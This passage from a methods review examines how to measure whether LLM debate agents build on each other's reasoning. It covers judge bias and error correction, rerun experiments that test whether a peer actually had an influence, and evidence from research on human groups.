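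The judge should also not know which model wrote a turn. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Models had chosen the ingredients from a shared list, so writing style could not reveal who chose them. The judges gave an average rating of about 4.9 when told that a selection was their own and 4.5 when told that another language model had made it. All ten rated selections higher under the "own" label, and the true source made almost no difference.

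Researchers coding a discussion can replace model names with neutral labels such as A, B and C. The labels must stay the same within a discussion, because the judge has to tell an agent's own earlier argument from a peer's. They should change between discussions so that the judge does not associate a letter with a style. Researchers also need to edit any sentence in which an agent names its model or developer.

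### Whether judges favour their own family

Text keeps its style after names are removed, so a judge might still score text from its own model family more generously. The evidence from 2026 on this is mixed.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that model judges preferred answers from their own family in all four families tested: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared pairs of answers from different families. Answers from the judge's own family were written by a model of a different size, so no judge rated its own answers. On average, answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. The effect ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

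Awuni and colleagues measured how much Qwen and Yi judges favour answers from their own model family by comparing different judges on the same answers. This put the bias at 7.6 points for both families. Comparing how each judge treats its own family's answers with how it treats everyone else's gives Qwen an apparent bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, but that comparison mixes favouritism with quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The preference remained after the researchers adjusted for human judgements of quality. It shrank by 61% when they adjusted for how predictable each judge found the text, which suggests that familiarity accounts for much of it.

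Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, did not find a clear preference among models for their own text. He reanalysed 21,828 choices in which five models picked between a description written by a person and one written by a model. Judges favoured their own model's text by 1.9 percentage points more than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study would probably have detected an effect of about 3.4 points or more, but not a smaller one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models from the same company, showed no sign of favouring each other's text, but one pair is too few to be conclusive.

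All five models preferred model-written text. For products, they chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. A panel of judges from different model families would not cancel out a preference they all have, and only the comparison with human codes would reveal it.

Other work suggests that self-preference depends on the judge and the task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models on a set of medical questions, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for Llama models. Bias was comparatively low on instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) revisits four well-known studies and attributes an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured to judges' uncertainty on difficult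 questions.

These studies asked judges which answer was better or whether it met a criterion, and did not ask them to code transactivity. A precise rule, such as whether removing a peer's fact would break the argument, may leave less room for taste. Researchers can test this by having judges from two families code the same turns. Suppose they get the following invented rates of transactive turns:

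| Judge | Turns by family P | Turns by family Q |
|---|---|---|
| From family P | 70% | 60% |
| From family Q | 55% | 53% |

The judge from P is more lenient overall, which is not favouritism. But it puts P's agents 10 points ahead of Q's, while the judge from Q puts them only 2 points ahead. The judge from P may be favouring P, or the judge from Q may be favouring Q. Human codes for both families would show which gap is closer to the truth.

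### Correcting for known mistakes

A judge with known error rates can still give a useful estimate of how many turns are transactive. Researchers need to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured on the human-coded sample. If the human codes are taken as correct, sensitivity is the share of transactive turns that the judge codes as transactive, and specificity is the share of other turns that it codes as not transactive.

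The judge's yes codes come from transactive turns that it recognises and from other turns that it mistakes for transactive ones:

*observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way:

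*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a judge codes 66% of turns as transactive, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. If 60 of 100 turns are transactive, the judge correctly codes 54 of them as transactive and wrongly codes 12 of the other 40 the same way, which gives the observed 66.

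The correction is only as precise as the two error rates. If they come from 200 human-coded turns, 120 transactive and 80 not, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 51% to 69%, even if the judge has coded enough turns to make its 66% practically exact. The interval would be wider if many of the human-coded turns came from the same few discussions.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to handle this uncertainty. GPT-5.4 classified whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then used these error rates to correct its results on a much larger set. To get confidence intervals, they repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and varying the error rates. A study of AI debates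 would resample whole discussions instead of papers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge makes the correction unstable because the denominator approaches zero. A judge that passes every turn has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, which makes the denominator zero and leaves the correction undefined. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations. Without human codes, that result could not put any limit on the true number of failures.

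Ceiling effects also make the judge's specificity hard to estimate. If 95% of turns are transactive, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten that are not. Researchers can have people code extra turns that the judge marked as non-transactive, but they must then correct for the uneven sampling when calculating error rates.

The error rates also have to apply to the transcripts being corrected, which is the main reason to collect fresh human codes for each model family. Suppose that in each of two families, agents build on each other's reasoning in 60% of turns. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both families, but a specificity of 0.70 for the first and 0.85 for the second. It will label 66% of the first family's turns as building on another agent's reasoning, and 60% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first family's error rates gives 60% and 50%, which widens a false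 difference from 6 points to 10.

Applying one family's error rates to another sometimes gives an impossible result. If the judge codes 95% of a third family's turns as transactive, correcting that figure with the first family's error rates gives 108%. A rate above 100% can arise by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means that the judge's error rates are different for the new family.

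Another method does not require separate error rates. In its simplest form, researchers take the human rate in the coded sample and add the difference between the judge's rate on all turns and its rate in that sample. If people code 58% of the sample as transactive, and the judge codes 64% of the sample and 66% of all turns, the estimate is 60%. The sample must be representative of the turns being scored, so this method also needs fresh human codes for each family.

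Both methods correct the rate for a whole set of turns and don't identify which turns the judge miscoded, but they can change a comparison with the re-paired baseline. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 codes 60% of real turns and 45% of re-paired turns as transactive. The corrected rates are 50% and 25%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 25. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both sets. It may not, because a re-paired turn can mention a point that no longer appears in any peer's message, so people should code a sample of re-paired turns too.

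## Experiments that test whether a peer's reasoning had an effect

Even perfect coding can't show that a peer's reasoning had an effect, because it records what an agent wrote, not what the agent would have written without its peers. In turn 4 of the pump discussion, for example, A might have chosen Y first and then written the sum to justify it, and the transcript would look the same. Asking A why it switched would not resolve this, because the reasons a language model gives may not describe how it reached its answer.

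Researchers can test for influence by rerunning an agent from the same point in a discussion and changing one part of what it reads. A person would remember the first attempt, but the agent starts afresh. There are five main interventions:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection control | Removes all peer messages | Would the agent have changed its answer anyway? |
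| Positions without reasons | Keeps the peers' answers and removes their reasons | Are the answers enough? |
| Reasons without positions | Keeps the reasons and removes the stated answers | Do the reasons work without the answers? |
| Replacement | Swaps the message for filler or for a message about another question | Does the content matter, or would any text do? |
| Early answer | Makes the agent answer before it writes its own reasoning | Had the agent already reached its new answer? |

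Forcing an early answer differs from the other interventions because the agent still reads everything. This method shows when an answer became available, but not which part of the discussion produced it.

### Asking again without peers

Hao and colleagues built their study around the reflection control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. On 1,040 of these questions, each agent answered again in three separate runs, all starting from its first answer. In the reflection run it saw only that answer. In the second run it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third it saw their reasons too. The resulting 5,200 cases divide as follows:

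| What the agent did | Cases | Share | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer on reflection | 1,923 | 37.0% | 727 | 452 |
| Held steady on reflection, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing positions | 960 | 18.5% | 349 | 295 |
| Held steady in both of those runs, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 146 | 166 |
| Kept its answer in all three runs | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – |
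| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% | – | – |

The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. Because so many agents changed their answers on reflection, counting changed answers in an ordinary debate would greatly exaggerate the peers' influence.

The size of this effect depends on the model and the prompt. On the same test, 11.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents changed their answers on reflection, compared with 74.1% of Qwen3-Plus agents. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A reflection control therefore has to use the same wording as the debate prompt, and it should give the agent the same record of its own work. Hao and colleagues showed agents their earlier answers but not their earlier reasons, which may have made those answers easier to abandon.

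Subtracting the reflection rate from the debate rate can also mislead. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% of its answers on reflection but only 47.8% after seeing its peers' positions, so the difference is negative even though the peers clearly had an effect. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing other answers may have steadied a model that was very unstable when asked to reconsider.

Comparing individual agents across runs avoids that problem, but it can make random switching look like a peer's influence. Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer in the reflection control, 960 (29.3%) adopted a peer's answer after seeing positions alone. Hao and colleagues ran the reflection control only once for each agent, and some of these agents might have changed their answer in a second run. For example, an agent that switches to a certain answer in 30% of runs, whatever it reads, has a 70% chance of keeping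 its original answer in the reflection control. It then has a 30% chance of appearing to follow any peer who gave that answer.

Another of their experiments suggests that chance does not explain most of the effect. It used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. Agents picked a particular wrong answer 8.2% of the time when they reflected without anyone having mentioned it, and 63.6% of the time when one peer gave that answer without reasons.

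### Positions without reasons

Agents can improve a great deal by following their peers' answers alone. Hao and colleagues took 250 GPT-4o agents that had given wrong answers and showed each one four peers' answers without reasons. Afterwards, 5.6% of the agents were right when none of the peers was, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. The transcript of such a debate could therefore show steady improvement even though no agent had read an argument.

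An agent that sees only an answer may still work out a reason for it. In three of the four models in *Silent Dissent*, agents that gave in to the majority had internal representations of both the fact behind their peers' answer and the fact behind their own. Removing the peer's written reasons, as the positions-only run does, therefore does not guarantee that the agent follows the answer blindly.

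Adding the reasons changed more answers. On the disputed questions, 42.2% of agents were right after reflection, 44.5% after seeing positions and 45.9% after seeing reasons as well. But the 487 agents that changed their answers only after seeing reasons went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right.

The group's majority vote was no more accurate after agents read each other's reasons than after reflection. Across all 4,900 questions, it was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. The exchange of reasons corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens than reflection. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so a large gain is unlikely in this setting. The setting was narrow, though, because all five agents were copies of an old model and exchanged messages only once.

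*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with a noise control and with agents that corrected their own work in isolation. All three did much better than a single first answer. On a set of hard exam questions, self-correction did at least as well as debate for each of the three models tested.

### Reasons without positions

A vote can hide reasoning that affects individual agents, so Batra and colleagues used a more sensitive outcome. They ran debates between three copies of the same model on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. They used three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Instead of waiting for an agent to change its answer, they read the probabilities it assigned to the options:

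*margin = log(probability of the peer's answer) − log(probability of the agent's own earlier answer)*

Batra and colleagues measured this margin with four versions of the peers' messages: complete, answers only, reasons only, and none. For Qwen, adding only the answers raised the margin by 0.59 logits, which multiplies the odds of choosing the peer's answer over the agent's own by about 1.8. Adding only the reasons raised it by 1.31 logits, which multiplies those odds by about 3.7. They attribute 69% of the combined effect to reasons.

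That percentage is easiest to interpret when the two effects add up to the effect of the complete message. They nearly did for Qwen, where complete messages raised the margin by 1.95 logits. The sum of the separate effects was 0.69 logits smaller than the complete message's effect for Llama and 0.43 logits larger for Gemma. Reasons still had the larger effect wherever Batra and colleagues report the split, and they accounted for 60% of the combined effect for Gemma.

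Removing a peer's answer from its message is harder than removing its reasons. Batra and colleagues deleted the line stating the peer's final answer, but the reasoning above it could still give the answer away. *When Debate Helps* (2026) describes a stricter version that removes every stated answer and every reference to an option, then compares correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length. Even this version cannot remove what an argument implies. If A's message in turn 4 ended with "X costs 1,400 over five years", B could easily infer that A now preferred Y.

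The effect of a message also depends on who seems to have written it. Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier opinion without changing a word. The new label shifted the margin towards the text by 0.75 logits for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

A short description of the peer also affected the margin. Changing the peer's stated track record from poor to strong moved the margin by 0.56 to 1.91 logits, depending on the model. Changing its status from a member of the public to a professor had a smaller effect in every model. An experiment on reasoning therefore has to keep names, labels and reputations the same in every run.

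### Filler and borrowed messages

A message can influence an agent by looking like an argument, even if it doesn't contain one. Hao and colleagues tested this on 500 cases, again chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. A prompt told the agent that it had previously given the right answer, and one peer then proposed a wrong one. The table shows how often agents adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
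|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Wrong answer and generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong answer and plausible reasons about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The generic text consisted of statements such as that the answer fitted the overall context of the question. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 23 points more often after a message with plausible reasons than after a bare answer, and the generic text alone produced about 14 of those points. DeepSeek was less likely to adopt the wrong answer after the generic text than after a plain claim that the answer was correct. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often when the reasons dealt with the actual question than when they were generic, which is good evidence that content matters. However, the messages with specific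 reasons were also about 100 tokens longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content.

The overall rates would not apply to an ordinary debate, because the peer was often proposing an answer that the agent already found plausible. In 193 of the 500 cases, contrary to the prompt, GPT-4o had originally given that answer itself.

A message about another question is a more realistic replacement than filler. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, used this method on agents that pass each other internal states instead of text. They replaced a message with one of about the same length that the same sender had produced for a different example. They measured how much the receiver's predictions changed and whether its performance got worse. They also checked whether the receiver could have generated equally useful content itself.

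This resembles the re-paired baseline, except that researchers swap the messages before the agent responds. The result therefore shows the messages' effect on the agent's response, not just how well a finished turn fits them.

*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) shows why such a control is needed. It measured how much a group could gain if an ideal selector, which knew the right answers, chose for each question whether an agent should use a peer's message. Rotating the answer options, or inserting a message about another question, created about as much potential gain, so the gain alone does not show that the peer's message contained useful information. Any disturbance makes an agent right on some questions it would have got wrong, and a selector that knows the answers can pick those out.

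### Answers reached before the agent writes

An agent in a debate usually reads its peers' messages, writes its reasoning and gives an answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning led to the answer. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed all the agent's written reasoning, and made it choose an option immediately. They checked whether this early choice matched the answer it had given after reasoning.

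| Model | Early match in debate | Early match in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

For Qwen, about two thirds of the changes in debate had already happened before the agent wrote anything. An agent that writes "Having considered B's argument, I now see…" may therefore be explaining a choice it had already made. This is a serious problem for text codes, because the passage a coder scores as building on a peer's reasoning may have played no part in the decision.

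Part of the gap between debate and reflection arises because an agent in a debate has usually just read the new answer in another agent's message. In reflection, the agent sees only its own earlier response and has to find a new answer itself, which may take some writing.

Batra and colleagues also replaced Qwen's own reasoning with other text. Repeating the sentence "Let me work through this carefully" left the gap in early matches between debate and reflection intact, at 47.3 points. Inserting reasoning that the model had written for another question reduced the gap from 43.0 points to 4.6. Batra and colleagues conclude that text that merely looks like reasoning does not preserve the effect. But most of the reduction came from reflection, where early matches rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while those in debate fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%. The irrelevant reasoning may have made the agent less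 likely to keep its previous answer, which makes this control hard to interpret.

**An early answer can still rest on the peer's reasoning.** The agent may be able to use the peer's argument without writing it out again, just as someone who reads a correct proof can accept the theorem without copying the proof. The experiment on answers and reasons supports this interpretation, since Qwen's choice moved more in response to the peers' reasons than to their answers. The early-answer test therefore casts doubt on the reasoning the receiving agent writes, not on the reasoning it reads.

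Researchers could combine the two experiments to help separate these possibilities, forcing an early answer after complete messages, after answers alone and after reasons alone. If agents switched early as often after answers alone as after complete messages, the peers' reasons would have added little. If they switched early mainly when they saw the reasons, the decision would depend on those reasons even though the agent had not yet written any of its own.

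An agent's own reasoning can also make it less likely to go along with its peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) put twelve models under pressure from a unanimous majority. The models conformed in 13.3% of cases when they had to answer directly, and in 6.7% when the prompt told them to reason first. Writing out reasoning can therefore affect the decision, even if many of the changes that Batra and colleagues studied came before the writing.

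### Disagreement that leaves positions in place

Agents can also argue at length without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three agents discuss 50 political and social survey questions with no correct answer. Some committees used a single model, and others combined GPT-5.6 models with each other or with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In each turn, an agent replied to a peer, rated its agreement with that peer, and restated its choice and reasons.

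Before each turn, the agent received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. Agents reported strong agreement with their peer in 70.7 to 96.3% of friendly turns, depending on the committee, and in only 9.5 to 19.3% of hostile ones. A separate model judge, which saw the replies but not the ratings or instructions, mostly confirmed that the text matched the reported agreement. Yet in debates between two agents, agents changed their choice in only 4.1 to 5.2% of turns. Across all the committees, 92.2 to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones.

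Qian then privately instructed some agents to oppose the message they were answering. The share of recipients that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but only 7.7% of their choices changed, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Critical engagement could therefore be coded much more often in one set of transcripts than in the other, even though the agents' positions stayed nearly the same.

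Qian's agents were much more stable than those in Hao and colleagues' study, where 37% changed on reflection. The studies used different models and questions, and Hao and colleagues looked only at questions on which the agents disagreed. Qian's agents could also see their own earlier statements. Qwen gave the option it had chosen an average probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% when it could see its own answer. A peer's argument may therefore do little to change an agent's position once the agent has stated it.

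Agents often switched their choice when they conceded to a peer. Qian looked at turns in which a peer had leaned towards disagreement and the agent then reported strong agreement with the peer. The agent switched its choice in all of these turns in committees made up of GPT-5.6 models, and in 55% of them in mixed committees. Each kind of committee had only 16 to 20 such turns. The agent also wrote its agreement rating and its choice in the same response, so both may reflect a single decision.

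In one of these concessions, an agent had answered that homosexuality was "not a moral issue". Its peer argued that people would ordinarily take the question to be about relationships as well as orientation, so "morally acceptable" was a clearer answer. The agent accepted this and switched. The peer had raised a point missing from the agent's earlier reasoning, much as C did with the filters.

**An agent can improve its argument without changing its answer.** In another debate, two agents completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. One criticised two of the other's supporting claims, that university is equally important for everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other agent kept its answer but dropped the first claim and replaced the second with a principle of equal access. A measure based on changed positions would record no effect,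 even though the agent's argument had become more careful.

Qian has some evidence that such effects are common in one model. Agents read either the peer's actual argument or filler of about the same length, then rated how much they agreed with their own earlier statement. When the peer had pushed back, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons. When the peer had strongly agreed, the same drop occurred in 1 of 87. Inkling's ratings hardly moved. The argument included the peer's position as well as its reasons, so this test shows that the message's content mattered but can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the position.

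### What final positions are drawn towards

If peers often fail to move an agent, something else must help to determine where it ends up. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, propose that each agent has an anchor, a belief that keeps pulling on its stated opinion. In their model, an agent updates the probability it gives each answer like this when it has one neighbour:

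*new belief = old belief + α × (neighbour's belief − old belief) + β × (anchor − old belief)*

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's influence on the agent, and β is the strength of the anchor's. Suppose an agent and its neighbour both give a diagnosis a probability of 0.60, the agent's anchor is 0.95 and β is 0.34. The neighbour has no effect because the two agree, but the anchor raises the agent's belief to 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35, or about 0.72. In a model that only averages the agents' opinions, no belief could rise above the highest starting value.

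Pokharel and Dantu tested this on medical diagnosis. Three copies of a model each gave probabilities for possible diseases, read one neighbour's answer and reasons, and updated their own over five rounds. The probability of the right diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above every agent's starting value in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, and in about a quarter of runs with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu then estimated the anchors from the sequence of stated probabilities. The final opinions lay within the range of the estimated anchors in 60 to 74% of runs, depending on the model.

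That result is limited evidence because the anchors were estimated from the same runs they were used to explain. A better test is whether anchors estimated from some runs predict another run on the same case. For Llama, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed from round to round, while simpler averaging models explained about 5%. For Qwen, it did no better than the simpler models, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the positive result comes from only one language model and that they inferred the anchors without finding them inside the model.

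Their model also allows another explanation. Two agents that independently favour the same diagnosis have some reason to become more confident when they learn that they agree, so a peer's message could raise both agents' confidence above its starting value without any hidden belief. Rerunning the agents without their neighbours would help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent with a hidden belief should drift towards it even when alone.

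Other agents' starting positions also matter. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time. This can make groups look more certain without making them much more accurate. Debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote over first answers for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points more accurate for Llama, though the Llama gain is uncertain. Compared with reflection, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer from 6.6% to 9.8% for Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama, and by 3.6 points for Gemma.

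Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

*effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)*

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. Three agents count as three voters if their mistakes are unrelated, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions that initially divided the group, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

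The long debates also show that what agents write about their peers can be a poor guide to how peers influence them. Llama agents referred to their peers in 39.3% of responses early on and in 60.3% by the end, while changes of answer became rare. In 70% of the Llama groups, no agent changed its answer after the first exchange, compared with only 14% of the groups in reflection. Peers therefore seem to have kept agents from changing their answers, an effect that neither the references nor a count of changed answers would measure.

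### Crossing text codes with causal effects

Text codes and causal tests can therefore disagree in both directions. To place the pump turns in a table, we have to assume what reruns would show. Suppose researchers rerun each turn many times and change only the message it responds to. This is A's turn 1 for turn 2, C's turn 3 for turn 4, and A's turn 4 for turn 5. The following rates are invented:

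| Version of the peer's message | Turn 2: B chooses X | Turn 4: A chooses Y | Turn 5: B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| Position without reasons | 96% | – | 30% |
| Filler | 95% | 15% | 10% |

Turn 4 has no positions-only run because C reported the filter cost without choosing a pump. On these assumptions, and using the two-part rule for transactivity, the turns fall into three different cells:

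| | Peer's reasoning changed the position | Peer's reasoning did not change the position |
|---|---|---|
| **Coded as transactive** | Turn 4: A uses C's filter cost and switches to Y | Turn 2: B repeats A's argument but would have chosen X anyway |
| **Not coded as transactive** | Turn 5: B only says that it agrees, but switched because of A's sum | A turn that ignores its peers and would have been the same without them |

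Turn 5 is the case that a text code cannot detect. B wrote nothing about A's arithmetic, yet B chose Y 55 percentage points more often with the arithmetic than without it. If B had also chosen Y in 85% of the positions-only runs, the turn would move to the bottom right cell, because B would be following A's choice rather than its reasoning.

Turn 4 would move to the top right if A also switched to Y in 90% of the filler runs. A's use of the filter cost would still be a good example of integration in the text, but A would have made the same choice without it. Turn 2 would move to the bottom right under the strict operational rule, which gives no credit for repetition.

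These results show how often B tends to choose Y, but they can't establish what caused its choice in a single message. B chooses Y in 85 of 100 runs with A's complete message and in 30 of 100 when it sees only A's position. If the arithmetic never discourages B from choosing Y, about 55 of those 85 choices, or 65%, depend on it. The transcript can't show whether the original turn 5 was one of them. The estimate also requires many runs. With 50 of each kind, the 95% interval for the 55-point difference would extend from about 39 to 71 points.

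The column an agent falls under also depends on which outcome is measured. The agent that revised its case about university education would fall under "did not change the position", even if its peer's criticism was the only cause of the revision. To detect this kind of effect, researchers could compare the reasons an agent gives after the real message with those it gives after filler, using coders who don't know which message the agent received. Qian's judge had a category for statements whose reasons changed while the conclusion stayed the same, but the study reports only changes of conclusion.

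Rerunning every turn this way would take a lot of computation, so researchers could test a random sample of coded and uncoded turns. If peers' reasoning had an effect in 60% of the coded turns and 20% of the others, the code would be a useful indicator of influence. If the rates were 60% and 55%, it would be almost useless for that purpose, however well the coders agreed.

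## Whether such talk predicts results in human groups

Even when a peer's reasoning changes someone's mind, the change can be for the worse. Researchers have therefore looked at whether groups of people who reason transactively get better results. They have measured three kinds of result, which later summaries often run together:

- **Individual learning:** what each member knows or can do alone afterwards, such as whether B could later compare two boilers without help.
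- **Quality of a joint product:** how good the group's plan, report or diagram is, such as whether the advice to the buyer covers price, filters and years of use.
- **Correctness of a group decision:** whether the group picked the right answer. For a buyer who needs a pump for five years and cares only about cost, that is Y.

Most of the research comes from education, so much of it measures learning. Learning is only indirect evidence about a group's own conclusions, meaning its joint products and decisions, because a group can reach the right answer through one member while the others learn nothing.

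### What individuals learn

Azmitia and Montgomery (1993) studied 11-year-olds who worked in pairs, with either a friend or an acquaintance. The children had to work out which pizza ingredients had made characters in a story ill, which requires comparing meals that differ in only one ingredient. Friends justified their suggestions more often than acquaintances did, elaborated more on each other's proposals and had more conflicts. They also did better, but only on the hardest problems. The kind of talk linked to success was transactive conflict, in which the children worked on each other's reasoning while disagreeing.

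Rosé and colleagues cite this study as evidence of a correlation between transactivity and learning gains. Wen, Maki and colleagues (2016), in *Transactivity as a Predictor of Future Collaborative Knowledge Integration in Team-Based Learning*, cite it as evidence of better problem solving. These claims differ because two children may solve a problem together that neither could solve alone the next day.

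Hartup and Zajac (1997) reviewed 13 studies in *Friends as Coworkers* and found that most of the evidence favoured friends over non-friends on cognitive tasks, including creative work and finding scarce resources. Friends may also try harder or know each other's strengths, so comparing them with acquaintances doesn't isolate the effect of transactive talk.

Stephanie Teasley (1997) analyzed two studies of scientific reasoning to see how much the partner matters. In one study, whose task Popov, van Leeuwen and Buis (2017) describe in *Are you with me or not?*, students predicted a race car's speed before it went onto the track. Pairs that had transactive discussions improved more than pairs that did not. The other study included children who worked alone. Both they and the pairs improved, and in both groups improvement was related to talk in general. Pairs produced more transactive talk and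 reached a more complex understanding faster, but some children who worked alone also produced transactive talk, by working on their own earlier reasoning. A correlation between transactive talk and learning therefore doesn't show that the partner contributed anything.

Experiments that change how people talk give stronger evidence than correlations. Many use collaboration scripts, which are instructions, often built into software, for how learners should interact. *The role of content support and transactivity* (Vogel, Kollar and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of such experiments, and the same team published a fuller meta-analysis in 2017. Scripts improved knowledge of the subject by 0.20 standard deviations and collaboration skills by 0.95, compared with unguided collaboration. The effect on knowledge was larger when a script prompted learners to build on each other's contributions,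 and when learners got help with the content, such as worked examples.

That is the best evidence from this research that prompting transactive activity helps people learn. But it compares scripts by what they asked learners to do, which may differ from what the learners did, and scripts that prompt transactive activity may also differ from others in other ways. *Good for learning, bad for motivation?* (Radkowitsch, Vogel and Fischer, 2020), a later meta-analysis of 53 studies, found effects of 0.24 on knowledge and 0.72 on collaboration skills. In both analyses, scripts improved collaboration skills much more than knowledge of the subject.

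Training students in transactive communication has had mixed results. In *Analyzing first-semester chemistry students' transactive talk and problem-solving activities*, Hauck, Steffen and Melle (2024) summarise a 2015 experiment by Jurkowski and Hänze in which trained students did better than untrained ones on a later test. A 2024 training experiment also increased transactive statements but did not change how much students learned.

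Hauck and colleagues studied 77 students in 21 small groups who wrote glossaries and drew concept maps about chemical bonding. Students improved more in groups that drew consequences from their joint work, but what a student already knew was the strongest predictor.

Prins (2020), in *Transactivity in heterogeneous cooperative dialogues in elementary education*, coded the group discussions of 56 primary-school pupils. The pupils hardly ever reasoned about each other's contributions, and the amount they did had no effect on individual learning. Because that amount varied so little between pupils, the study is better evidence that such talk is rare without support than that it doesn't work.

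### How good the joint product is

Wen and colleagues tested whether people who had reasoned transactively with each other would later make better teams. They recruited crowd workers online and ran the experiment in four steps:

1. Each participant read about one energy source: coal, wind, nuclear or hydro power.
2. Each wrote a proposal recommending an energy source for a city.
3. Everyone posted their proposals in a forum and wrote at least five replies to other people's. The instructions asked them to elaborate on, build upon, question or argue against the ideas in the posts.
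4. Teams of four, with one expert on each energy source, chose between four energy plans and wrote a joint proposal.

A classifier coded the forum replies using the two-part rule. Its agreement with a human coder, measured by kappa, was 0.615. An algorithm formed half of the 54 teams by grouping people who had exchanged many transactive posts. People in the other half were assigned at random, apart from the mix of experts.

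Two raters who didn't know how the teams had formed scored the proposals. A team gained points for each requirement it considered correctly, each comparison it made and each valid consideration it added, and lost points for incorrect statements. The score measures the quality of a joint product. The raters gave no points for choosing a particular plan, and no plan met all of the city's requirements.

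The matched teams averaged 11.74 points and the random teams 9.37. Wen and colleagues report an effect of 3.54 standard deviations, which Rosé and colleagues repeat as three. **This figure is almost certainly too large.** It comes from dividing the difference of 2.37 points by 0.67, which the paper labels a standard deviation. If scores had varied that little between teams, the test statistic *F* would have been about 169, but the paper reports 6.13. That value fits if 0.67 is the standard error of each average. The effect then follows from *F* and the 27 teams in each group:

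*effect size = √(F × 2 / teams per group) = √(6.13 × 2 / 27) ≈ 0.67 standard deviations*

An effect of 0.67 is still substantial, but across all the teams, the correlation between earlier transactive exchange and the proposal score was only 0.26, so the exchange accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The result is also less certain than it would be with 54 independent teams, because the researchers applied each matching method to whole batches of participants, five batches per method, and then analysed the teams as if they were independent.

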